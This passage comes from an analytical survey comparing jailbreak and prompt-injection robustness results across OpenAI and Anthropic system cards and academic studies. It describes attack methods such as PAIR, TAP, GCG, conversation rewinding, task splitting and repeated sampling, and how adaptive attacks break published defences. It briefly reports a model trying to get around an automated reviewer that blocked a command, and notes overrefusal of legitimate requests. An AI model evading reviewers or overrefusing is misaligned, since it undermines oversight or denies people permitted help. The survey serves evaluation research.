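OpenAI was less careful in its post about Astra. One bullet point lists the cybersecurity result as 91.5% for Astra and 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, without repeating the warning. Someone who read only that bullet point could easily take the figures as a fair comparison.

The held-out attacker helps check whether Astra also became better at resisting attackers that didn't supply its training data. OpenAI gives only one combined score for both halves of each category, but that score sets a minimum for the held-out half. If all of Astra's failures were in that half, its failure rate there would be twice the overall rate, or 5.4% on high-risk biology and 17% on cybersecurity. So Astra resisted at least 94.6% of the held-out prompts on high-risk biology and 83% of those on cybersecurity. This is good evidence that its resistance extends beyond the attackers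 used in training, although OpenAI doesn't explain in the section how much the held-out attacker differed from them.

OpenAI also ran an adaptive test on Astra. As with GPT-5.6, the attackers came from internal red-teaming exercises, and OpenAI plotted worst-case defender success against the attempt budget. OpenAI had not trained Astra against these attackers, which it describes as "quite different" from those used in training. Astra did better than the earlier models, and OpenAI calls this promising evidence that the benefits of its robustness training carry over to new attacks.

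The adaptive test is probably the fairer of the two for comparing Astra with older models, because its attackers can adjust to each model, while the static prompts target Astra's predecessors. Some bias may remain if the red-teaming exercises behind the attackers also used older models. OpenAI published only a chart, so the section gives no exact figure for the improvement.

GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna also did better than the two older models on both tests. But OpenAI cautions that some of Luna's higher scores may reflect a broader tendency to refuse requests, including legitimate ones. A model that refused everything would score 100% on the static test. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than the GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 models to refuse harmless requests, so excessive refusal is unlikely to explain Astra's gains.

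In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), an update from 7 October, the jailbreak section lists the multi-turn test but no static one.

### A regression in GPT-6.2

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on 17 November, covers GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the card, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that OpenAI observed regressions in jailbreak resistance and then adjusted both models' refusal boundaries for high-risk requests. Mowshowitz welcomes the plain reporting but says the problem was only partly mitigated.

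A refusal boundary is the line between what a model will answer and what it will refuse. Making it stricter can raise a jailbreak score because the model refuses more, even if it gets no better at recognising disguised requests. The model may then also refuse some legitimate questions. A jailbreak score from after the adjustment would be more informative alongside a measure of how often the models refuse harmless requests.

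Such changes can greatly affect the results of a model-only test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early variant rarely refused requests about evading biological screening when its external classifiers were off, and that an updated variant refused all of them.

### Which scores can readers compare?

OpenAI's published scores for o3 and GPT-5.6 Sol do not show which model is more robust, because the two models faced different kinds of attacks. In April 2025, o3 scored 0.97 on StrongREJECT, which tested it against common attacks from published research. GPT-5.6 Sol, released fifteen months later, resisted only 5.8% of the high-risk biology attacks in the Astra card, but attacker models wrote those prompts specifically to defeat GPT models.

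The GPT-5.6 card repeats the Astra card's warning against comparing scores from different cards. OpenAI attached the warning to a test of difficult requests, but policies, graders and datasets can also change for jailbreak tests. An older model's score in a new card can also differ from its original score, even on the same test, because OpenAI may have tested a later version of the model than the one it first released.

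Small revisions to a test can also affect its results. The Astra card includes a test of whether models try to get around an automated reviewer that has blocked a command. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 5% of cases in the original results and 7.3% in the September appendix, after OpenAI had slightly updated this and other tests.

Comparisons are most reliable between models in the same table, provided the test wasn't built to defeat some of them. In the static Astra test, that means comparing the three GPT-6 models with one another. Astra scored higher than GPT-6 Sol in all five categories, with no overlap between their confidence intervals. Astra also scored higher than Luna in all five, but their intervals overlap on cybersecurity, so that difference is less certain.

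The same table doesn't reliably show whether GPT-5.6 Sol was more robust than GPT-5.5 Thinking. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse on high-risk biology and better on severe violence, and the intervals don't overlap in either case. But OpenAI doesn't say which earlier models the attackers targeted. If they mostly targeted one of these two models on a given subject, that model would tend to look weaker on it.

Scores from different system cards may not be comparable, even when the benchmark has the same name. On StrongREJECT, o3 scored 0.97 and GPT-5.2 Instant scored 0.878, but the drop isn't good evidence that OpenAI's models became easier to jailbreak during 2025. OpenAI could have changed its policies or its grader in the eight months between the cards. The models also have different purposes, since o3 reasons before it answers and GPT-5.2 Instant is built for speed.

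Readers should compare multi-turn results within the September chart, not between the July and September charts, because OpenAI said in July that it was still revising the test. The September chart includes earlier models for comparison.

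## What do the other developers report?

Anthropic published StrongREJECT scores for its Claude models in May 2025, a month after OpenAI reported a score of 0.97 for o3. Both companies have since moved to other tests. This comparison covers only those two companies, not Google, xAI, Meta or the Chinese developers. Anthropic spreads its evidence on misuse over several chapters of its recent system cards, and many of the percentages come from tests that involve no jailbreak.

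### StrongREJECT on Claude Opus 4

For the Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 card, Anthropic used a version of an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, without safety training to write jailbreaks for each forbidden request using various known techniques. Anthropic switched off the extra safeguards it calls ASL-3 protections, so the scores mostly describe the trained models rather than the products.

Anthropic reported two rates, and lower is better for both. The "best score" is the share of requests on which at least one jailbreak succeeded. The "top 3 average" is the mean success rate of the three most effective techniques. Anthropic ran the test with and without extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before answering.

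| Model | Extended thinking | Best score | Top 3 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Off | 18.21% | 7.14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | On | 2.24% | 1.17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 6.71% | 2.66% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 2.24% | 1.38% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Off | 31.95% | 8.09% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | On | 10.22% | 4.05% |

The StrongREJECT section of the card doesn't give the number of requests, but readers can work it out. Every best score matches a whole number of requests out of 313, the size of the full StrongREJECT set. Opus 4's 18.21% is 57 requests, and its 2.24% with extended thinking is seven. The top 3 averages fit in the same way if three techniques each faced all 313 requests, which makes 939 verdicts:

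$$\frac{57}{313}=18.21\%,\qquad \frac{67}{939}=7.14\%.$$

All twelve figures fit, which would be very unlikely by chance. So Anthropic almost certainly used the whole request set and graded each answer as a success or failure rather than averaging StrongREJECT's scores for usefulness.

Anthropic describes the second column as covering the top three techniques "per prompt", but it most likely picked the three techniques that worked best over the whole test. If it had chosen the best three separately for each request, at least one of the three would have succeeded on every broken request, and the average could not be less than a third of the best score. For Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking, a third of the best score is 10.65%, but the reported average is 8.09%.

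In that case, the three strongest techniques had 76 successes against Sonnet 3.7, while the full collection broke 100 requests. At least 24 of those requests must have been broken only by weaker techniques. A tester who dropped the weaker techniques to save time would have missed those requests.

The best score also depends on how many techniques the attacker had, but Anthropic doesn't give that number or name the grader in the section.

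All this makes it hard to compare Opus 4 with o3. Converted to defender success rates, Anthropic's four figures for Opus 4 are 0.82, 0.93, 0.98 and 0.99. Two are below o3's 0.97 and two are above it. The figures with extended thinking are more comparable because o3 always reasons before it answers, but the two companies used different graders and may have combined the techniques differently.

Comparisons within Anthropic's table are more reliable. Without extended thinking, attackers succeeded on 57 requests against Opus 4 and 21 against the smaller Sonnet 4. With it, they succeeded on seven of 313 against each model. That result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 4.5%, so it can't be used to rank models that differ only slightly. But the drop from 57 to seven on Opus 4 is far too large to be chance.

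Extended thinking didn't achieve this by making Opus 4 refuse everything. In a separate test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Opus 4 refused 0.12% without extended thinking and 0.02% with it. But those requests were plain, so the test can't show whether the model had become more likely to refuse legitimate requests that look like jailbreaks.

Anthropic also held thousands of longer conversations with the models, some automated and some conducted by policy experts. It gave no success rates for these, but reported that the models sometimes gave answers that were not clearly harmless when a conversation was very long or the user presented it as research or education.

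### Harder requests in place of known jailbreaks

StrongREJECT soon disappeared from Anthropic's lists of safeguard tests. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.1, published that August, lists tests of single requests, child safety and bias, but not StrongREJECT. The addendum is short, but the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published that February, is more than 200 pages long and has no StrongREJECT section either.

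The Opus 4.6 card instead includes "higher-difficulty" sets of harmful and harmless requests, along with ambiguous requests and multi-turn conversations. Anthropic says it developed several new safeguard tests because the older ones were nearing saturation. StrongREJECT would fit that description, since attacks succeeded on only seven of its 313 requests, but Anthropic doesn't name it as one of the older tests.

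By September 2026, the main test of single requests covered 16 policy areas in seven languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports the "harmless response rate", the share of harmful requests that the model answered without helping with the harm. The test's description mentions no jailbreak technique, and the test measures how a model handles harmful requests made directly.

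Anthropic gives two figures for most models. One is for the model with no added instructions, reached through the API, the service other companies use to build products. The other is for claude.ai, Anthropic's own chat product, where a system prompt gives the model standing safety instructions. Anthropic measures both without the real-time monitoring it uses in production.

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
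|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |

The system prompt changes the ranking. Fable 5.1 has the lowest score of the four through the API but almost ties for the highest on claude.ai, where the system prompt alone cuts its failure rate from 5.33% to 0.47%. A company that builds on the API without writing its own safety instructions gets the 5.33% rate.

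Part of Fable 5.1's low API score comes from the grading. Most of the gap between it and Opus 5 was in requests about illegal drugs. Fable 5.1 tended to refuse these requests but then add related practical details meant to reduce harm. Anthropic grades this test conservatively, so it marked many such answers as failures even when they discouraged drug use. Some of them would probably have passed under HarmBench's clear-attempt rule.

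Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the next flagship, was published three weeks later. It reports a slightly lower harmless response rate than Opus 5's, again mainly because of requests about illegal substances.

Models score lower on harmful requests when they act as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools. Anthropic reports on its Transparency Hub that it gave Claude models 61 harmful coding requests, ten times each, without the product's extra safeguards. Mythos 5.1 refused 88.5% of the time, Sonnet 5.5 85.2% and Opus 5.5 81.0%. These were also plain requests with no jailbreak attempt, so a reader who looked only for jailbreak scores would miss this weakness.

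### Simulated users

Anthropic's set of multi-turn conversations is the closest replacement for a model-only jailbreak test. For each scenario, policy experts specify a user's persona, aims and tactics. In the Fable 5.1 tests, Claude Opus 4.6 played that user and tried to steer the target gradually towards a harmful outcome. The score is the share of conversations in which the target behaved appropriately throughout, so one bad answer fails the whole conversation.

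This attack is only partly adaptive. The simulated user writes its messages as the conversation develops, but it follows a specification and doesn't start over with a new plan when the first one fails. OpenAI's worst-case measure for GPT-6 Astra is stricter because it gives the attacker repeated attempts and counts the model as having failed if any of them succeeds.

If failures were independent, a model that behaved appropriately in 95% of single conversations would behave appropriately in ten in a row only about 60% of the time. One developer could therefore publish 95% and another 60% for the same behaviour.

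The choice of attacker may also make the test easier. Anthropic removed the safety training from the model that wrote its StrongREJECT attacks, but it doesn't say it did the same for the model that simulates the user. A model that still has its safety training might hold back when asked to play someone malicious.

Anthropic uses a different grading rubric for each subject and warns readers not to compare scores between subjects. The rubrics also change. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic replaced its test on influence operations, which are covert campaigns to sway public opinion. The new version has 16 scenarios with ten conversations each and counts partial help as harmful. The 160 conversations provide less evidence than 160 unrelated ones would, because the ten in each scenario share a persona and an aim.

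Anthropic published the Fable 5.1 results as charts. For Opus 5.5, it described the changes from Opus 5 in words, reporting that the model did better in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about influence operations and about tracking and surveillance. An overall average could have hidden both changes.

The Transparency Hub does give numbers for one subject, elections. Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model from October 2026, responded appropriately throughout 99% of multi-turn conversations on the API and 98% on claude.ai. Its predecessor, Haiku 4.5, did so in 93% and 87%. The older model did worse on claude.ai than on the API, so the safety benefit of a system prompt in one test doesn't carry over to all others.

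### An attacker with 400 calls

The most demanding automated jailbreak test in Anthropic's Fable 5.1 card, called rewind-attacker, covers only cybersecurity and targets the model together with its filters. An AI model without safety training acts as a human red teamer and tries to get the protected model to help with an offensive task, such as building ransomware or exploiting a known software flaw.

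The attacker can call the target up to 400 times. It finds out when a filter blocks a message, and it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something else. A refusal normally stays in the conversation and may make the target more cautious afterwards. Going back removes the refusal, so the attacker loses only one call.

The number of separate attempts within the 400-call limit varies from run to run, because some calls continue a promising conversation and others start a new branch. Because the attempt budget isn't fixed, readers can't place the result on OpenAI's charts.

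Success is also harder than in most jailbreak tests. Each task sets a concrete goal in an isolated computing environment, and a program checks whether the attacker reached it. An AI grader also looks for runs that passed by cheating. This largely avoids counting empty jailbreaks like those Souly and colleagues found. But an attacker who extracts a lot of dangerous help and then fails at the final step scores nothing, so a low success rate can partly reflect how difficult the tasks are.

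Since its previous cards, Anthropic has removed two tasks from the test, added seven, brought in a newer cheating grader and settled on eight runs per model. It ran the new version on Fable 5.1 and retested Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, so readers can compare all four models on the same test. The chart shows Fable 5.1 as about as robust as Fable 5.

### Eleven breaks or none

Anthropic also paid outside companies to attack Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards. Its account of their work shows how much a count of jailbreaks depends on how a jailbreak is defined. Testers at Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. Their tasks required a working exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw) for publicly known vulnerabilities.

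Trajectory Labs reported 11 candidate breaks across four tasks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and found that one involved identifying and repairing a flaw, which Anthropic's policy allows. In the other ten, the testers had split the job into smaller requests that were each defensive or educational. Fable 5.1 never received the overall aim, and the safeguards blocked requests that stated it. Six of the ten sessions produced no working exploit. The other four produced one only with the help of a second, less capable model, which supplied the critical steps.

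The testers first reported 11 breaks. The count falls to 10 after excluding permitted work, to 4 if a break requires a working exploit, and to 0 if Fable 5.1 must produce that exploit alone. Anthropic uses the last standard when it says the testers obtained no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 by itself.

That standard is reasonable for judging whether the filters enforced the policy, but the four sessions matter more for judging what an attacker gained. Anthropic expects that less capable models could have produced comparable results unaided, which would mean Fable 5.1 added little. It does not present this as the result of testing a weaker model alone.

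The other contractors found less. 10a Labs ran more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing that could serve as a weapon. Gray Swan, an AI security company, used Shade, an automated attacker trained on a range of red-teaming strategies. One test covered 100 harmful questions and 100 dual-use ones, which have both legitimate and harmful purposes. Shade got useful information on two of the dual-use questions and none of the harmful ones.

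The combined attack success rate is 1%, and the separate rates are 0% and 2%. With zero successes in 100, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, and Anthropic doesn't say how many times Shade could try each question.

### What "no critical-severity jailbreak" means

Anthropic reports that it has not found evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for either Fable 5.1 or Opus 5.5. This is its main jailbreak finding for both models, and it is not expressed as a rate. The term "critical-severity" comes from a draft framework that Anthropic worked on with partners in Glasswing, its programme for securing software, and published when it made Claude Fable 5 available again.

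The framework considers four properties of a jailbreak: how far it takes attackers beyond what they could already do, how many offensive tasks it works on, how much human effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily an attacker could find it. A critical jailbreak might be universal, easy to find and easy to use, on a model that adds a great deal to an attacker's abilities.

A developer can truthfully report no critical jailbreak while knowing of several lesser ones. A technique that reliably worked on only one task, or that took an expert several days to adapt, would probably not count as critical. Anthropic says it doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust. A finding of no critical jailbreak is more relevant to the risk of serious harm than an average over hundreds of requests, but readers can't use it to measure improvement between models.

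The Opus 5.5 card has the same limitation. Anthropic says the model's cyber safeguards are about as robust as those on Fable 5.1, and that it has temporarily set a wider safety margin against jailbreaks while it works to reduce the classifiers' false alarms. Some of the protection therefore comes with more false alarms for legitimate users.

### Similar figures for a different attack

Anthropic's clearest figures by number of attempts are for prompt injection, an attack that uses planted instructions. Anthropic publishes the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 and 15 attempts on a benchmark from Gray Swan and two government institutes. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 83.2% of the time against Haiku 4.5, 7.1% against Haiku 5.5 and 1.0% against Opus 5.5.

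These numbers measure resistance to prompt injection, although they look just like jailbreak results. A section of the Opus 4.6 card on "adaptive attackers" also concerns prompt injection. A model can be good at resisting jailbreaks and poor at resisting prompt injections, or the reverse, because the two attacks test different things. A jailbreak comes from a user who wants forbidden help, whereas in a prompt injection the user may be the victim, and the model has to recognise that the instructions come from somebody else.

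The chapters on alignment, which examine whether a model acts as its developer intended, contain some evidence on jailbreak-like behaviour. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted misuse better than Sonnet 4.6 overall but was slightly more susceptible to harmful system prompts and to prefilling, where the user writes the start of the model's answer. It also found that Mythos 5.1 accepted users' unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5.

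The newest card, for Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, is arranged in broadly the same way. Anthropic announced the models on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), which describes strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the card in order, with separate parts on cybersecurity, harmful requests, agents and alignment, so a reader looking for the card's evidence on misuse has to check all four.

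### Anthropic and OpenAI side by side

The table compares one card from spring 2025 with one from September 2026 for each company. A benchmark counts only if the developer used it to test jailbreaks, not prompt injection.

| Developer and card | Named public benchmark | Adaptive attack | How the company gave the adaptive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) | StrongREJECT | None in the jailbreak section | – |
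| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) | StrongREJECT | Multi-turn conversations | In words, without rates |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | None in the jailbreak section | Multi-turn attackers, on the model alone | Chart by number of attempts |
| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5.1 (September 2026) | None | Simulated users, on the model alone; rewind-attacker, on the model with its filters | Charts |

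The Claude 4 card reports both a named benchmark and an adaptive attack, while the other three cards each report only one of these. The newer tests are more realistic because they respond to refusals, as real attackers do. They are also private, so outsiders can't repeat them. The two companies' adaptive tests differ in their subjects, their attackers and whether the filters were on.

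## How much do results change when the attacker adapts or tries again?

An adaptive attacker can often beat a defence more than 90% of the time even when fixed attacks almost never do. The difference comes partly from learning what the target blocks and partly just from having more tries, since it is easier to succeed once in fifty tries than on a single try.

### Types of attack and what they cost

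Attacks that use published templates require the fewest resources. The attacker disguises a forbidden request with a ready-made template, such as an encoding or a fictional frame, and sends it to the target model. Each try takes one query.

In automatic rewriting, a second model rephrases the request. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) still counts this as a static attack if the second model never receives the target's answer. *The Trojan Example* (2025) combines a template with five rounds of rewriting and estimates the cost at under two cents per attempt at GPT-4o's prices, nearly all of it for querying the target rather than rewriting.

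In guided search, an attacker model reads the target's answers, revises its prompt and tries again. The well-known method PAIR refines a prompt in a loop, while TAP grows a tree of alternative prompts and drops the weaker branches. Failed runs add to the tokens needed for each success. In *ASTRA* (2025), PAIR used about 10,600 tokens per run but succeeded only 30.7% of the time, so each success took about 34,700 tokens. The paper's own method used more than twice as many tokens per run but slightly fewer per success, because it failed less often. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), which rebuilds attacks from their published descriptions, found that several came close to PAIR's success rate with far fewer tokens.

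Each try at a multi-turn attack takes several messages, and the attacker also has to decide when to change direction, start again or stop.

An attacker with access to a model's internals can calculate which changes to a prompt would make a harmful answer more likely. GCG, which HarmBench also used, works this way. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports that GCG takes 500 steps of 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to optimise a string of only 20 tokens. Outsiders can run it directly only on models whose weights they have.

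Human experts, such as the Trajectory Labs testers who attacked Fable 5.1, are slow and expensive, but they often need fewer queries than a program does.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve published defences. For most of these, the developers had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They had usually tested against a fixed set of known attacks, or with a general search method that didn't account for how the defence worked.

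Nasr and colleagues instead chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. They used GCG, an evolutionary search in which a model varies earlier attempts, and reinforcement learning, which trains the attacker model on its successes and failures. The ASR rose above 90% for most of the defences.

| Defence | How it works | Meant to stop | Adaptive result |
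|---|---|---|---|
| RPO | Adds an optimised safety instruction | Jailbreaks | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model against attacks | Jailbreaks | 100% |
| Spotlighting; Prompt Sandwiching | Mark or repeat trusted text | Prompt injection | Above 95% for both |
| StruQ | Trains the model against attacks | Prompt injection | Success in every case |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model against attacks | Prompt injection | 96% |
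| Protect AI; PromptGuard; Model Armor | Filter suspicious text | Prompt injection | 90% or more for each |
| PIGuard | Filters suspicious text | Prompt injection | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Checks whether a text disrupts a hidden task | Prompt injection | Over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Repeats the task without the user's request and compares the actions | Prompt injection | 95% when the attacker knew the defence |

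MetaSecAlign's developers had reported an attack success rate of 2% on a standard benchmark's static attacks, and the evolutionary search raised it to 96%. Against MELON, the search reached 76% without any information about how the defence worked and 95% with full knowledge of it.

The static test could also overstate how much a defence helped. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, adding PIGuard cut the ASR of a fixed template from 30% to zero, but under the search it cut the ASR from 100% to 71%. The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no added defence, yet the search succeeded on 75% of the same scenarios. Successful searches typically needed about 58 queries.

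Nasr and colleagues also ran an online contest, covering only prompt injection, with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. At least one person succeeded on each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted, while the search succeeded on 69% of them with up to 800 queries per scenario.

That comparison favours the human participants, because hundreds of them could try a scenario, while the search had only one run. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two scored lower than the search. Most individual submissions failed, and on one challenge that used Prompt Sandwiching, only 0.2% of submissions beat GPT-5 Mini. The 100% figure therefore depends partly on the number and variety of people who tried.

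Only two of the twelve defences were designed for jailbreaks, so the study provides less evidence about jailbreaks than its headline suggests. The team also tested each defence separately, whereas frontier developers usually combine several. Still, the results show that a near-zero ASR on known attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who has studied it.

### Static and adaptive attacks on Claude

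*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (June 2026) found a similar gap on jailbreaks alone in two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5. Researchers at the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence (AI4I) attacked the models using 7,826 forbidden requests on subjects ranging from fraud to child safety. Three grader models from different companies checked each apparent success, and at least two had to agree that the answer was harmful.

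| Attack family | Uses the target's answers? | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP, a tree search | Yes | 11.51% | 6.10% |
| PAIR, a rewriting loop | Yes | 7.98% | 4.30% |
| Persuasive rewriting | No | 3.67% | 0.54% |
| Static disguises | No | 0.18% | 0.04% |

The PAIR figures cover only some of the subjects, and those subjects differ between the two models. The other three rows cover all 7,826 requests for both models.

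The static disguises, which included encodings, split-up requests and role-play templates, succeeded in 85 of 46,956 attempts on Opus 4.8. The table slightly understates their strength, because each attempt used one disguise, while a PAIR attempt could use up to 96 prompts. An attacker who tried all six disguises on every request would still have succeeded on at most 85 of the 7,826 requests, or 1.1%, which is about a tenth of the tree search's success rate.

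Of TAP's 477 successes on Fable 5, 247 came at the first of its three steps. More steps would probably have added progressively fewer successes. Success rates also varied widely by subject. On Opus 4.8, TAP succeeded on 27.6% of the child-safety requests but only 3.0% of those about intellectual property.

A later edition of *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface* (Franco, 2026) lowers the TAP figures to 8.5% for Opus 4.8 and 5.0% for Fable 5. It uses five graders and requires four to agree, because one of the original three had approved almost everything. The adaptive attacks are still far stronger than the static ones with either panel.

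The later edition also shows that Fable 5's advantage under TAP came mostly from not answering. Across TAP and persuasive rewriting, Fable 5 replied to 56% of attempts and Opus 4.8 to 91%. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded about as often on Fable 5 (9.7%) as on Opus 4.8 (10.1%). TAP's lower overall success rate on Fable 5 is still real protection, because an attacker gains nothing from an empty reply.

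Adaptive search doesn't always do much better than a single attempt. Franco also tested Fable 5.1, where TAP succeeded 8.8% of the time and a single persuasive rewrite succeeded 7.6% of the time. The same kind of rewrite had succeeded 0.4% of the time on Fable 5 under the stricter panel. A newer attacker model wrote the prompts for Fable 5.1, so some of this increase may come from a better attacker rather than a weaker target.

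### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

As with OpenAI's worst-case measure, $K$ independent tries that each have a chance $p$ of success all fail with probability $(1-p)^K$. The attacker's chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^K.$$

If $p$ is 2% on every request, 50 tries succeed on about 64% of them:

$$1-0.98^{50}\approx0.64.$$

If the chance differs between requests, and request $i$ breaks with probability $p_i$ on each try, the expected ASR over $n$ requests is

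$$\alpha_K=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[1-(1-p_i)^K\right].$$

Now suppose that each try has a 20% chance of succeeding on one request in ten and no chance on the other nine. The average ASR for a single try is again 2%. But after 50 tries the attack has succeeded on nearly all the vulnerable requests and none of the others, so the ASR levels off near 10%.

The table compares these two cases with a more gradual mixture, in which attacks rarely succeed on most requests but often succeed on a few. All three have the same ASR on the first try.

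| Tries per request | Every request at 2% | Gradual mixture | One in ten at 20%, the rest at zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 13% | 9% |
| 50 | 64% | 31% | 10% |
| 100 | 87% | 39% | 10% |

If tries are independent, an average attack success rate (ASR) of 2% on one try could become anything from 2% to 64% after 50 tries, depending on how vulnerability varies across requests. It stays at 2% if 2% of requests break every time and the rest never do, and it reaches 64% if every request has the same 2% chance of breaking on each try.

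A worst-case curve, like the one OpenAI published for GPT-6 Astra, is more useful than a single rate because it shows how attack success changes with more tries. If the curve soon levels off, the failures come from a limited set of requests that the model handles poorly, which the developer can look for and fix. If success keeps rising, an attacker who keeps trying can expect to succeed on many of the other requests too.

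*Depth, Not Breadth* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows, on the small open model Gemma 2 9B, that a defence can stop more individual tries than another but fail on more requests when each is tried repeatedly. SAGE, a defence that asks the model to judge each request before answering it, stopped 99.8% of individual tries, but 12 of the 100 requests got through at least once in 100 tries. A separate filter stopped 95.6% of tries, but only 10 requests got through at least once.

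The filter let through about 440 of 10,000 tries, all on the same ten requests, so those requests got through about 44% of the time on average. SAGE let through only about 20 tries, but they were spread over 12 requests. A persistent attacker could therefore get slightly more requests past SAGE than past the filter, even though the rates per try alone make SAGE look much safer.

Zhang and colleagues attribute part of SAGE's problem to its design, in which the model's judgement of a request varies between tries, so each retry also gives the attacker another chance at a favourable judgement. They recommend screening requests in a separate step that always gives the same verdict on the same input, but they didn't measure how much this would slow responses or increase wrongful refusals.

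### Predicting what more tries would do

Testing thousands of tries on every request is expensive, so some researchers try to predict the result from a smaller test. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that the chances $p_i$ follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities. If its two parameters are $a$ and $b$, then for large $K$

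$$\alpha_K\approx1-\frac{\Gamma(a+b)}{\Gamma(b)}K^{-a},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The parameter $a$ controls how quickly the remaining requests break. The gradual mixture in the table above uses $a=0.2$ and $b=9.8$.

Using 100 tries per request, Feng and colleagues' best method predicted the attack success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found that which of two attacks did better could depend on the number of tries. On GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that makes small random changes to the text did worse than a more sophisticated one on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

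The formula depends on how many requests are very hard to break. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains that the chance of every try failing on a given request shrinks exponentially with more tries, but the average failure rate over many requests can fall much more slowly because the hardest requests take many more tries to break. For Llama 3 8B, one of the models in that study, too few requests were hard enough to produce this pattern. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) ran up to about 10,000 tries on open models and found that success didn't follow one fixed power law. Forecasting from 100 tries to 1,000 may therefore be reasonable, but forecasting much further is risky.

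A widely used model receives so many requests that failures too rare to appear in a small test can still occur in use. Developers therefore also need to know about the requests most likely to make the model fail. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) found in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that the highest failure probability in a sample of requests grows predictably with sample size. They used this to forecast rare failures across up to a thousand times more requests than they had tested.

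### Asking again without a jailbreak

An attacker can jailbreak a model by repeating the same request. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so a model can refuse a request on one try and answer it on the next. A setting called temperature controls how random the output is.

Chouldechova and colleagues examined how repeated tries affect results after finding an uneven comparison by Huang and colleagues. On Llama 2, Huang and colleagues reported a success rate of 0.89 for their attack and 0.31 for a rival, GCG, but they counted the best of 392 answers for their own attack and a single answer for GCG. Even an attack with a 1% chance of success per try will succeed at least once in 392 tries 98% of the time. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG 392 tries as well, using the strings it produced during its 500 steps.

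They then repeated the experiment on two Llama 2 models, sampling 49 answers to each of 100 requests at each of 49 settings. The ASR for a single answer stayed near 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, although the original study had concluded that some settings made the models more vulnerable. The ASR for the best of 49 answers rose with temperature because more requests went from almost no chance of success to a small chance, which has little effect on one try but adds up over 49.

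They also tested repetition on 160 requests that another team had used to compare 17 jailbreak methods. They sent each request unchanged to Llama 2 7B 50 times at a high temperature, and at least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The other team had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on this model and below 60% for most of the rest. The two teams used different graders, and some of the requests were not clearly harmful, so the 83% doesn't prove that repetition is nearly as good as the best jailbreak. But it is a strong reason to give unmodified requests as many tries as the attack gets when testing a new attack.

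A more recent experiment, in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026), used a normal temperature and clearer requests. The researchers sent 50 AdvBench requests to Llama 2 7B. None succeeded with one try each, but with 100 tries each, about 42% produced at least one answer judged harmful when read by hand. The researchers call this an informal estimate, and automatic graders gave figures from 50% to 100%. A single refusal therefore didn't mean that Llama 2 would always refuse, though it is an old and small model, and current frontier models may behave quite differently.

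### Does adapting help, or only trying more?

Adaptive attacks almost always get more tries than the fixed attacks that researchers compare them with. *AutoAdv* (2025), for example, reports that its attacker succeeded 86% of the time with five turns of conversation and 35% with one, and credits the improvement to adapting. But if each of five independent tries had a 35% chance, at least one would succeed 88% of the time:

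$$1-(1-0.35)^5\approx0.88.$$

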